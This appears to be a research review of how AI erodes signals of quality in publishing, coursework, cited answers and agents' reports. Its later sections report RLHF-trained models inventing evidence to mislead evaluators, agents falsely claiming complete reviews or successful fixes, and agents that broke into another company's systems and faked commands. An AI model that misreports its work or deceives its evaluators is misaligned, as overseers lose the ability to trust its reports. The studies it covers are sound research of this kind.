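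A fabricated reference gives this away, because nobody can have read a work that does not exist. A list without any is harder to interpret. Suppose an author pastes in k references without checking them, and the AI system invents each one with probability f:

chance that all the references exist = (1 − f)^k

In experiments from 2023 to 2025 that Zhao and colleagues cite, between 20% and 91% of AI-generated references were fabricated. At a rate of 20%, a careless author who pasted in ten references would have only an 11% chance of a clean list, meaning one with no fabrications. If careful authors always have clean lists, they are about 9 times as likely as the careless author to have one. At a fabrication rate of 1%, the careless author's chance rises to 90%, and careful authors are only 1.1 times as likely to have a clean list.

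Some models may already be close to that lower rate. Stanford researchers found that the newest ones almost never invent references, according to Gubailovsky's *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more* (2026), a Russian news report. But *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* found that 28% of 300 medical references from three somewhat older models, including GPT-5.3, did not exist. As authors move to better models, fabricated references should become rarer, and an editor will learn less from their absence about whether the author read anything.

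Citations to real works that don't support the claim will remain. Zhao and colleagues believe these are already more common than fabricated citations, and looking up a title can't reveal them.

AI leads some people to read more widely. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books there 26% more often, relative to those who came through Google. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that authors who adopted AI cited newer works and, on some archives, more books. An editor therefore can't tell from a varied reference list whether someone followed up an AI system's suggestions or only pasted them in.

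### Reviews written with AI

Editors have to judge reviews as well as papers. A detailed, well-written review used to suggest that an expert had spent hours on the manuscript. *AI-assisted peer review*, a survey of the research, cites an estimate that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline and in those by less confident reviewers. At *Organization Science*, more than 30% of reviews now contain some AI writing.

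Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript and controlled for each reviewer's usual habits. A fully AI-written review would be 2.4 standard deviations harder to read than one written without AI. It would also emphasize theory more and data less, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation. It would be about as long, so an editor who judged care by length, as the evaluators of Goldberg's padded reviews seem to have done, would notice nothing wrong.

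The measure of emphasis is crude because it counts words such as "mechanism" and "sample". The shares for contribution, clarity and statistical methods also did not change significantly. But the heavily AI-written reviews resembled one another more in the mix of topics they covered. Journals ask several people to review a paper partly so that one will catch what another misses. If two reviewers paste in similar AI comments, the second review adds little to the first, even when both are correct.

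Manuscripts with more AI-written reviews were not detectably more likely to be rejected. Gartenberg and colleagues suspect that editors ignore these reviews and rely on their own judgment or the other reviewers. But the margin of error runs from a rejection rate about 9 percentage points lower to one 15 points higher, so the reviews may have some influence.

### The load on editors

*Organization Science* has kept up by recruiting more volunteers. It went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, but some deputy editors still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. In the journal's *More Versus Better, Part III*, the same four editors write that rejecting quickly made manuscripts takes time away from developing good ones.

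Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, said in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles a "sheen" but "the underlying argument isn't quite there". Editors could once reject many weak papers after a page or two. If the prose is smooth throughout, they have to follow the argument far enough to find out what is missing. Wexler also finds it disheartening that some of these papers come from her own colleagues.

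Small publications are also receiving more submissions. *The New Atlantis* received fewer than ten unsolicited submissions a month before ChatGPT and 83 in July 2026, according to Entangled Text. Fabricated references also make more work for editors who take them seriously. The editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to scholars who had been credited with works they never wrote. One of them, Sarah Richardson, described her experience in Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026).

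Kusumegi and colleagues worry that overloaded editors will rely on authors' reputations and institutions, much as employers on Freelancer.com relied on reviews of past work. Editors would have some statistical grounds for this, since Zhao and colleagues found that arXiv authors who cited non-existent works had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors. But most newcomers don't invent references, so an editor who screened by track record would turn away careful beginners along with careless ones.

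## Coursework grades as evidence of learning

A teacher who sets sixty students the same integral doesn't need sixty copies of the answer. She sets it so that they learn by working it out, and so that she can see how much they have learned. If she can no longer judge that from their answers, marking them no longer serves its purpose. In contrast, a journal's readers can still use a sound paper that AI wrote, and an employer who misjudges a proposal may still get a working website.

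A correct solution used to be good evidence of learning because a student generally had to know the method to write one. An essay likewise suggested that its author had read the material and could build an argument from it. In Wojtowicz and DeDeo's terms, coursework was a proof of knowledge, though an imperfect one, since students could copy from friends or pay someone to do it. *Cheat sites and artificial intelligence usage in online introductory physics courses* (2023) describes students who averaged 83% on unsupervised exams but only 54% on supervised ones. Those who did well without supervision still tended to do well with it. A teacher can allow for marks that are too high for everyone as long as they still rank students who know more above those who know less.

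### Homework and supervised exams

Racovan, May and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, looked for that kind of failure in a programming course at Purdue University, using six spring terms between 2020 and 2026 that all had the same instructor. They scored each student's homework for signs of AI use, such as techniques the course had not taught and large blocks of code that appeared all at once. The correlation between these scores and results on supervised written exams was slightly positive in 2020 (0.16) and close to zero in 2022 and 2023, when little of the code showed such signs. It fell to −0.24 in 2024, −0.45 in 2025 and −0.54 in 2026.

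In 2026, staff reviewed the most suspicious work by hand and flagged 267 of 584 students. The flagged students averaged 61.9% on the exams, and the others averaged 73.5%. Weaker students may use AI more often, so these figures don't show that AI caused the low scores. Either way, the teacher has a problem, because the students who know least are the most likely to hand in code written by AI.

The largest study of homework marks comes from a county in central China. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 secondary-school pupils over 30 months and compared those who started using AI with those who never did. After about six months of use, homework marks were 18% higher, and time spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. Scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower.

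Among pupils who did not use AI, those with higher homework marks tended to get higher exam marks. This relationship reversed among AI users with above-average homework marks. For them, a higher homework mark was a sign of less learning, much as complex prose became a bad sign in AI-assisted preprints.

The exam effect should be treated with some caution because it is large, at 1.4 standard deviations, while the time saved on homework was only 5–6% of pupils' weekly study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils also used AI for smaller tasks and got less out of lessons because they had skipped the practice. The data on when pupils started using AI also come from their own answers to a single survey.

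Results from single classes are more dramatic but harder to interpret. Wang, Xia and Ye (2025), in *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics*, found correlations between homework and exam scores of about 0.50 in business calculus, 0.19 to 0.29 in a more advanced calculus course and −0.18 in one linear algebra class. With 25 to 30 students in a class, the margin of error on such a correlation is roughly ±0.4, and the researchers had no figures from before ChatGPT.

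*What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) analyses a widely publicized class of 59 students. On the midterm, 54 of them scored above 90, but their scores on the final ranged from 0 to 95, and the correlation between the two exams was 0.06. An earlier study found a correlation of 0.59 between unsupervised and supervised exams. The correlation in this class was lower partly because nearly all the midterm scores were above 90, which left little variation to correlate with the final. That lack of variation is also a failure for the teacher, because she can't use the midterm to identify who needs help.

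*Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) covers 1,066 students who took a compulsory Norwegian course on organization and leadership. From 2021 to 2024 the exam was take-home and permitted AI, and between 2.1% and 5.7% of students failed each year, according to *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026). In 2025 the university switched to a supervised closed-book exam, and 18.4% failed. But grades on the take-home exam had been broadly similar before and after ChatGPT's release. Students in 2025 also couldn't use books or notes, and that alone could explain much of the increase.

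### Learning less or measuring less

Homework marks can become a worse guide to exam results in two ways. A student who pastes in an AI system's answer may learn less. A student who works through the problem and then has AI correct the mistakes may learn as much as before, but the homework mark no longer shows what the student got wrong. A falling correlation between homework and exam marks is consistent with either or both.

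Researchers can separate what students learn from what AI helps them produce by assigning AI at random during practice and then giving everyone the same supervised exam. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) did this with nearly 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 48% higher than the control group in practice but about 17% lower on the exam, so they had learned less. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* reports that another group, which used a version of GPT-4 that acted as a tutor, improved even more in practice without the drop on the exam. Because practice scores rose in both groups, a teacher who saw only those scores could not have told which tool had harmed learning.

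A trial like this could also test directly whether coursework measures learning less well when students have AI. Researchers would check how closely practice scores predicted exam scores within each group. If students with AI did as well on the exam as the others, but their practice scores predicted their exam scores less closely, coursework would have become a worse measure without any loss of learning.

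*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) found signs of both problems on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. The study compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving parts of a graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. There was no detectable change among fifth-graders, who have less freedom to use AI.

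The researchers also examined a placement test that some students take under supervision and others take alone, using only questions that the platform had assigned at random. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% under supervision and rose by 85% without it. If students had previously answered 60% of word problems correctly in both settings, they would now answer 53% correctly with supervision and 74% without it. Supervised students could not use AI during the test, so their decline suggests that they had learned less beforehand. The rise among unsupervised students is very unlikely to reflect better learning, so the test had also become a worse measure of what students know.

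The estimate for supervised students is imprecise, with a margin of error from a 2% fall to a 44% fall. Rismanchian and colleagues could not observe who used AI, and four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The comparison will also be harder to repeat, because newer AI systems can read graphs and operate a web browser.

### Grades across whole universities

University records cover far more students than any trial, but grades are an indirect measure of learning. In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) analysed 507,076 enrolments in 319 courses at a large university in Texas. He measured each course's exposure to AI as the share of its required tasks that involved writing or coding before ChatGPT was released. After the release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in a course made up entirely of such tasks than in a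 course with none. The average course had an exposure of 0.24, which implies an extra increase of about 3 points.

The estimated effect of full exposure was about 18 points in courses that gave homework more weight, but in courses that gave it little weight the effect was only 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. If AI had mainly helped students learn, grades should have risen in the exam-heavy courses too.

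Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, are less worried. They compared courses at a large public university in the American Midwest by how much of the grade came from unsupervised work. They estimate that AI raised grades in the most exposed courses by 0.01 to 0.07 points on a four-point scale, depending on how long they assumed the pandemic's effects had lasted. An Israeli study by Hausman and colleagues, which they discuss, put the increase at 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100. The estimates from the three universities are mostly compatible, and the researchers disagree more about whether effects of this size matter than about the size itself.

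The Midwestern team also checked whether students' test scores from before college still predicted their grades. Before the pandemic, students who scored 100 points higher on the SAT, a US admissions test, averaged 0.21 grade points higher. After ChatGPT, the team found no detectable weakening of this link in exposed courses relative to others, and could rule out a relative decline of more than about a sixth.

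That result is less reassuring than it looks. Admissions tests measure what students could do when they arrived, so a strong student who has AI write every essay would still fit the old pattern. The archive of syllabuses also left out computer science and business administration, among other large programmes. Instructors can also keep average grades steady by marking more strictly, even if the grades go to different students.

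Stable marks can hide large changes in how students work. In *Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Goldstein and colleagues studied one assignment that Carnegie Mellon University kept essentially unchanged for ten semesters. Nearly everyone who attempted it got full marks, before and after ChatGPT's release. But between autumn 2022 and spring 2025, the total number of lines students changed on the way to a final answer grew almost tenfold. The researchers suspect that students were pasting in AI-written code, which often alters parts of a program that the student didn't ask to have changed. *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) likewise found steady assignment scores in a course where students could resubmit their code until it passed.

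### Marking AI-written scripts

Markers had trouble telling AI essays from students' essays almost from the start. *The Death of the Short-Form Physics Essay in the Coming AI Revolution* (2022) reports that five markers at Durham University gave ten AI-written essays an average of 71%, the same as the students' module average. In 2024, researchers at the University of Reading submitted AI-written answers to real exams without telling the markers, who noticed very few of them.

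Later tests have mostly agreed. In *Evaluating AI and Human Authorship Quality in Academic Writing through Physics Essays* (2024), five markers graded sixty essays and guessed whether a human or an AI had written each, and were right between 57% and 68% of the time. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), students' essays averaged 66.2 and AI essays 66.4. Both papers come from Durham and may share some essays, so their results may not be independent.

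In the 2026 paper, AI-written code scored 40.7 marks out of 70, compared with 64.3 for students. That gap has probably narrowed, since Racovan and colleagues say current coding assistants meet or exceed what their course's assignments require.

In *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025), researchers disguised GPT's answers for a blind test in a mathematics course by deleting restated questions and surplus headings and turning bullet points into paragraphs. They found that these small edits, which a student could make in minutes, were enough to disguise the answers.

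Marks for AI answers also vary much less than marks for students' answers. In *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics* (2025), AI averaged 71.1 and students 69.1 across eight first-year modules, but the standard deviation was 1.5 for AI and 15.1 for students. If a whole class handed in answers from that AI, their marks would differ by a point or two, and a marker could learn nothing about the students from those differences.

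The markers in these tests may have judged the work correctly, since an AI essay that gets 66 may well deserve it. The university makes a mistake when it treats the 66 as a measure of the student. A good essay shows that the process behind it can produce good essays. When students worked alone, that process was mostly their own thinking, so a fair mark for the essay was also a fair mark for the student.

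### Coursework that allows AI

Some teachers reply that coursework done with AI tests a skill that graduates will need. Scores on a ten-week team project at Carnegie Mellon rose after ChatGPT came out. A company that wants a working web service may not care whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

Teaching with AI doesn't necessarily harm learning, either. In *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (2026), students in an algorithms course who evaluated AI solutions did no worse on exams than those who solved the problems themselves. In *Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* (2025), students who learned programming with AI roughly matched earlier international averages on a final exam and did better at explaining code in plain English. The comparison was with past students at other universities, who may have differed in many ways.

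These results support using AI in teaching, but they don't show that a mark for AI-assisted work measures skill with AI. It can do so only if skilled users get clearly better results than unskilled ones, the same condition under which AI improves screening in Cowgill and colleagues' model. If the AI can earn 71 by itself, the mark mostly measures the AI's ability. Teachers therefore need tasks on which AI does badly without good direction, and they will have to replace those tasks as AI improves.

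Teachers can also allow AI on the assignment and test understanding separately. *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026) describes a course in which students took written quizzes in person, without AI, after their assignments. Students who reported using more AI did not do detectably worse on the quizzes. But the study had only 14 students, so it could have missed a correlation weaker than about 0.5.

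An evaluator outside education has to make the same distinction when a person submits an AI system's work. Suppose an analyst at the bank gives the overseer the report on the fraud detector, and the report is correct. She has learned that the analyst and his AI system can produce a correct report. She knows much less about whether he would notice a mistake in the next one, or what he would do if the fraudsters changed their methods. She can check the report's claims if the report is all she needs, but if she plans to rely on his judgment, she has to watch him work without the system or question him as in an oral exam.

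## How people judge answers and reports written by AI

Someone who asks an AI system a question sees only the answer, often with numbered links to web pages, and has to decide how far to trust it. Unlike smooth prose, a citation gives readers something to check, because they can open the page and see whether it supports the answer. Citations protect readers only if enough of them check, or if the cited pages usually support the answers.

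### Citations and trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers in March 2024. Participants saw either no citations, one per answer or five per answer. The researchers found the cited pages by entering each finished answer into a search engine. For some participants, they replaced these pages with pages found for other people's questions.

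Answers without citations averaged 7.73 for trust, those with one citation 8.10 and those with five 8.17, so most of the gain came with the first citation. After the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13, an increase that could easily be chance. But the citations appeared only as bracketed numbers, and participants had to hover over a number to see the web address. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). In the rest, random and relevant citations looked identical, so most of the gap between them probably reflects which people and questions fell into each group. Most likely, a bracketed number raised trust by about 0.4 points, whatever page it linked to.

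Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Checking may have made them doubtful, or they may have been more likely to check answers they already doubted. Those who hovered over a random link did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less. Hovering is also a weak check, because it shows the link's address but not what the page says.

Much more data comes from a public website where users put a question to two anonymous AI models with web search and vote for the better answer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected more than 12,000 votes there in the spring of 2025. They analysed the votes with a standard model of contests:

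log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + β × d

Here d is the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as length, measured in standard deviations. A β of zero means the feature was unrelated to the votes.

Voters tended to favor answers with more citations, almost as strongly when the citations were irrelevant (β = 0.27) as when they supported the claim (β = 0.29). Between two equally strong models, an answer with one standard deviation more citations of either kind would win about 57% of the votes. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. A language model sorted the citations into these groups for about 800 conversations. These figures are correlations, and an answer with many loosely related links may have come from a wider search that improved it in other ways.

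Researchers who judge scientific answers seem to have different preferences. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 choices between pairs of AI answers from a dataset called SciArena, and 169 from another called ResearchQA. They separated the number of citations from their diversity:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Eight citations of one paper score 0, while two citations each of four papers score 2. The table gives the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, for each extra standard deviation of a feature.

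| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Mismatches between text and reference list | not measured | −10.1 |
| Length | −1.2 (could be chance) | +21.4 |

Part of the conflict with Search Arena comes from what the researchers measured. Hou and colleagues compared answers with equally diverse sources, so an extra citation mostly repeated a source that the answer already cited, whereas in Search Arena it more often added a new one. The scientific judges also had expertise and access to the cited papers, while Search Arena users were members of the public asking about anything from sport to software. In SciArena, both answers drew on the same set of retrieved papers, so a longer reference list could not indicate a wider search.

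The experts could have penalized mismatches without reading the sources. A mismatch is a citation number with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that the text never cites, so a careful reader can spot one by comparing the text with the list. But a citation whose source doesn't support the claim would look normal in that comparison.

Showing readers the evidence behind an AI answer is of limited help. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people two answers to the same question, one of them objectively better, and asked which was more trustworthy. Many chose the worse answer when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. Showing the supporting passages increased trust in answers to factual and technical questions, but people largely ignored the passages when the question was a matter of opinion. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that links each claim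 in an AI answer to its evidence in scholarly papers. The 26 people who tried it trusted the AI less than they did with an ordinary interface, but they did not rely on its answers significantly less, though a study this small could have missed a modest change.

### How often the citations support the claim

Readers who never open a citation rely on the AI system to describe the cited page accurately. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten search-based models from five companies did this, using 11,200 questions from 28 online communities where people ask for expert advice on subjects from medicine to personal finance. They downloaded the cited pages and had a language model compare each page with the sentence that cited it. For 30.6% of the 761,495 citations they could evaluate, the sentence seriously distorted the page or had no basis in it.

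The rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model. GPT-5 was close to the worst at 42.3%, yet it chose the most suitable sources. Only 8.0% of its citations were to an unsuitable kind of site, such as a personal blog for a medical question, compared with 30.1% for Claude Haiku. A reader who glanced at the web addresses would therefore have preferred GPT-5's citations, although GPT-5 misrepresented its sources more than three times as often as Claude Haiku.

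Even a low failure rate affects many answers when each one has a dozen citations. About 13% of Claude Sonnet's citations failed the comparison, but 63% of its answers contained at least one that did. When Seo and colleagues also counted unsuitable sources and pages with the wrong purpose, such as advertisements cited for facts, the share of answers with at least one flawed citation ranged from 71% to 96% across models.

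A flawed citation does not make an answer wrong. All ten models gave the same answer to a question about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and every citation supported their claims. Models from Google and Perplexity cited marketing blogs, and 80–100% of their citations did not support what they had written. An overseer who tried to verify the answer through those links would have found little or no support for it.

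The estimates depend on an AI judge, although it agreed closely with human annotators on samples of 200. The researchers could download only 58% of the cited pages, and an incomplete download could make a sound citation look unsupported. Developers have since replaced several of these models. Among models from the same company, larger ones were hardly more faithful to their sources than smaller ones. At Perplexity, however, a model that reasoned before answering gave half as many citations as its counterpart, and its failure rate was 18%, compared with 34% for the counterpart.

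*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated long research reports by 14 models. The links generally worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest point for every provider. When models searched more, the links looked as good as before, but the claims citing them became less accurate. A long list of working, relevant links can therefore mean that the system gathered more material than it used correctly.

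### Length, formatting and confident tone

The strongest of these preferences in Search Arena was for longer answers (β = 0.33). Between equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 58% of the votes. For simple factual questions, β was less than half as large, presumably because a user who wants a date doesn't need a long answer.

Organizations that rank models by users' votes can use the same equation to adjust for style. They estimate how much length or the number of citations contributes to winning, then rank the models with that contribution removed. Without the adjustment, a developer could climb the ranking by making its model wordier. But the equation can't distinguish useful detail from padding, so the adjustment may unfairly penalize a model whose answers are longer because they contain more of what users needed.

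An experiment can show whether length itself raises ratings if it adds length and nothing else. Goldberg and colleagues padded reviews of conference papers in this way and saw the reviews' ratings rise, although AI did not write those reviews. The evidence from Hou and colleagues on AI answers is harder to interpret. In SciArena, with 23 models, length made no detectable difference once they accounted for content and citations. In ResearchQA, length had a very large effect, but every comparison was between the same two models. If judges preferred one of them for some other reason, and it also tended to write more, that preference would look like an effect of length.

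*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) provides some evidence against a general bias towards length. In conversations with about 400 people, neither the average length nor the readability of a chatbot's answers predicted how much it persuaded them. The experiment tested warmth and personalization, though, and changed length and readability only as a side effect. Personalized answers were just 21 words longer, a small difference compared with the padding in Goldberg's reviews.

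Fewer studies have tested formatting directly. When Miroyan and colleagues compared a model with and without web search on a general chat site, users leaned towards the version without search for tasks such as editing text. That version often used headings and numbered lists, which may have helped it. But the preference could be due to chance, and the researchers did not show users the same answer in two layouts.

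A confident tone can also mislead. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or wordy. They suspected that training on such judgments would teach models to write this way.

### What training on approval teaches

Developers commonly refine a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They collect people's judgments of its answers, train a second model to predict those judgments, and adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. The second model learns the evaluators' mistakes along with their good judgment. If evaluators overrate confident answers, training makes the first model's answers more confident, even though nobody intended it. Spence's job applicants had to guess what employers valued, whereas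 RLHF uses trial and error over huge numbers of answers to move the model toward what evaluators reward.

Wen and colleagues asked people to evaluate a model's output from before and after RLHF, without knowing which they were seeing. For reading questions, 35 people saw which of two answers about a long passage the model had chosen and its argument for that choice, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it.

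The reading model went through two versions of RLHF. One used general preferences from a public chat site, and the other used judgments of answers to the same kind of reading question. Evaluators' approval rates rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the models were trained, but the models' accuracy hardly improved.

| | All judgments that were wrong: before → after | Wrong answers that evaluators approved: before → after |
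|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained on the task, people who read its arguments and chose between two answers were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing at random. They were no less careful than before, since they used the full three minutes in both conditions. The programming students spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model.

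The models had become better at passing the checks that people in a hurry tend to make. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer at first and for the other by the end, which was easy to notice. Afterwards its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case it made up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator accepted the answer because of the statistics. The wrong programs became harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions, so the students relied on a few simple tests, which the programs passed.

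In the programming experiment, too few human judgments were available to train on, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because they had noticed that students usually wrote two or three simple tests. This weakens the result, because the model learned to satisfy the researchers' imitation of the evaluators' shortcut. But when the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models got more answers right and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the damage came from what the training rewarded.

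The models were also small, with seven billion parameters, and date from 2024. Today's models make fewer mistakes on such problems, and developers train them partly on tasks that a computer can check, where a wrong answer gets no reward, however persuasive it is. The experiment shows that ordinary training can lower an overseer's accuracy while improving her impression of the system, but it doesn't show how often current systems would mislead her.

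Training on people's preferences can also make citations look better without making them more accurate. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked 402 people which of two sentences more needed a citation, then trained five models on the answers. Afterward, three of the models agreed with people noticeably more often about where citations belong. The training did not address whether a source supported the sentence, so a model could get better at placing citations and still produce unsupported ones like those Seo and colleagues found.

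Many developers now replace some human judges with AI ones, which changes the biases without removing them. Three of the four AI judges that Hou and colleagues tested preferred longer answers in both datasets, and none penalized mismatched references as heavily as the human experts did.

### Agents' reports of their own work

AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and editing files, usually finish with a summary of what they did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared such summaries with complete records of the agents' actions. They gave twelve models tasks that required reading a whole folder, such as a security audit or a check of several mathematical proofs, and asked them to explain how they had done them. The files were short enough for every model to read in full. The researchers credited an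 agent with reading a file if it saw a single line that appeared in no other file.

Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report misled the user, either by claiming the review was complete or by not mentioning the unread files. That rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for one of the GPT-5.6 models, and more capable models in the same family were no more open about what they had skipped. The researchers had also planted defects in the files to see how the gaps would affect a user.

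| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

If every agent that opened all the files also said so, a claim of a complete review would be true in 366 of 775 cases, or 47%. The claim has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.9, so it is weaker evidence of a complete review than most users would assume. An admission of gaps is much more useful, because the user then knows that someone still has to read the rest.

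These rates don't apply to every task. Smyth and colleagues designed large folders with scattered evidence because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so an agent may do everything it reports on a short job. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training teaches agents to appear finished. On an easy task, agents that report finishing the work have generally done it, so rewarding the report also rewards the work. On a long, tedious task, claiming to have done the work takes far less effort than doing it. If the grader sees only the final report, an admission that six files remain unread may score lower than a false claim of completeness. The researchers did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI gave a similar one for false claims by its earlier model o3. OpenAI then trained models on impossible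 tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

The same problem occurs in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected 339 claims that agents admitted were false or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated the success of the task. In one case, a user reported missing database tables, and the agent announced a fix that had discarded every instruction for creating them. Because the collection includes only claims that users challenged and agents then withdrew, it can't show how common false reports are.

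Developers have published evidence of misbehaviour by their own systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, covers 886 sessions of internal use and describes how Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts, according to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026). In a later card, Anthropic rates Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, and its card also lists exaggerated claims of success among the misbehaviour seen in those tasks, as Smyth and colleagues point out.

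Some of the developers' figures are much more encouraging. Digital Applied (2026), a blog that reviewed Anthropic's card, reports that Fable 5 summarized code dishonestly 4.6% of the time, down from 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet in the tests by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. Both figures may be right, because the tasks were different. A model can become far more reliable on the kind of report its developer measures and remain unreliable on another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

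OpenAI advises users to supervise the agent's work on long coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Transformer objects that people who can't follow the work won't notice an error until the harm has happened, and that agents are attractive largely because they need no supervision. The overseer at the bank could check the command log instead of relying on the summary, but only if the agent could not edit the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis by the evaluation group METR of an incident this year in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. METR found faked commands in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

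## Rules that restore a cost: caps, fees, penalties, disclosure and reputation

AI has made writing easier, and journals, conferences and research funders have started to introduce rules that partly offset this. The rules limit how much each person can submit, charge for submissions, punish careless ones or favour people with a track record. Such a rule improves the papers that reach an editor only if it deters weak work more than strong work.

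A price can do this even if everyone pays the same amount. Suppose acceptance is worth V to any author, and reviewers reject 40% of strong papers and 90% of weak ones (invented figures). A fee on every submission deters authors of weak papers if it exceeds 0.1V, which is what they can expect to gain. Authors of strong papers still submit if it is below 0.6V. Now suppose the journal instead charges a penalty, D, only when it rejects a paper. Authors of weak papers stay away if

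0.9D > 0.1V, which means D > 0.11V,

and authors of strong papers still submit if

0.4D < 0.6V, which means D < 1.5V.

A submission fee or a penalty for rejection can separate strong papers from weak ones, but the penalty leaves more room for error because weak papers incur it more often. Both work only if authors know how good their papers are and reviewers can tell. If reviewers rejected strong and weak papers equally often, neither would separate them.

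### Caps on submissions

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Until then, its moderators had restricted only people who submitted far more papers than anyone could plausibly write. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's notice of the change, says AI has put in doubt how many papers that is, and describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. September's submissions had generated almost 9,000 support tickets. *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026) puts the number of volunteer moderators arXiv relies on at about 300, which works out at about 135 September submissions per moderator.

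This cap doesn't affect someone who submits one bad paper, but it makes a laboratory that finishes three good ones in a month hold one back. Because it limits quantity, it will raise quality mainly if the most prolific authors are also the weakest, or if authors hold back their worst papers. arXiv has some reason to expect the first. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said in a statement reported by Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time.

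Avasthi (2026) replies that arXiv should then have restricted those authors. The cap applies to every subject, although submissions in the AI category grew more than sixfold in two years while other categories doubled. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, but papers withdrawn before arXiv announces them do not, so authors have a reason to hold back work that a moderator might dislike. More broadly, Avasthi complains that arXiv has tied the pace of science to the hours its volunteers can spare.

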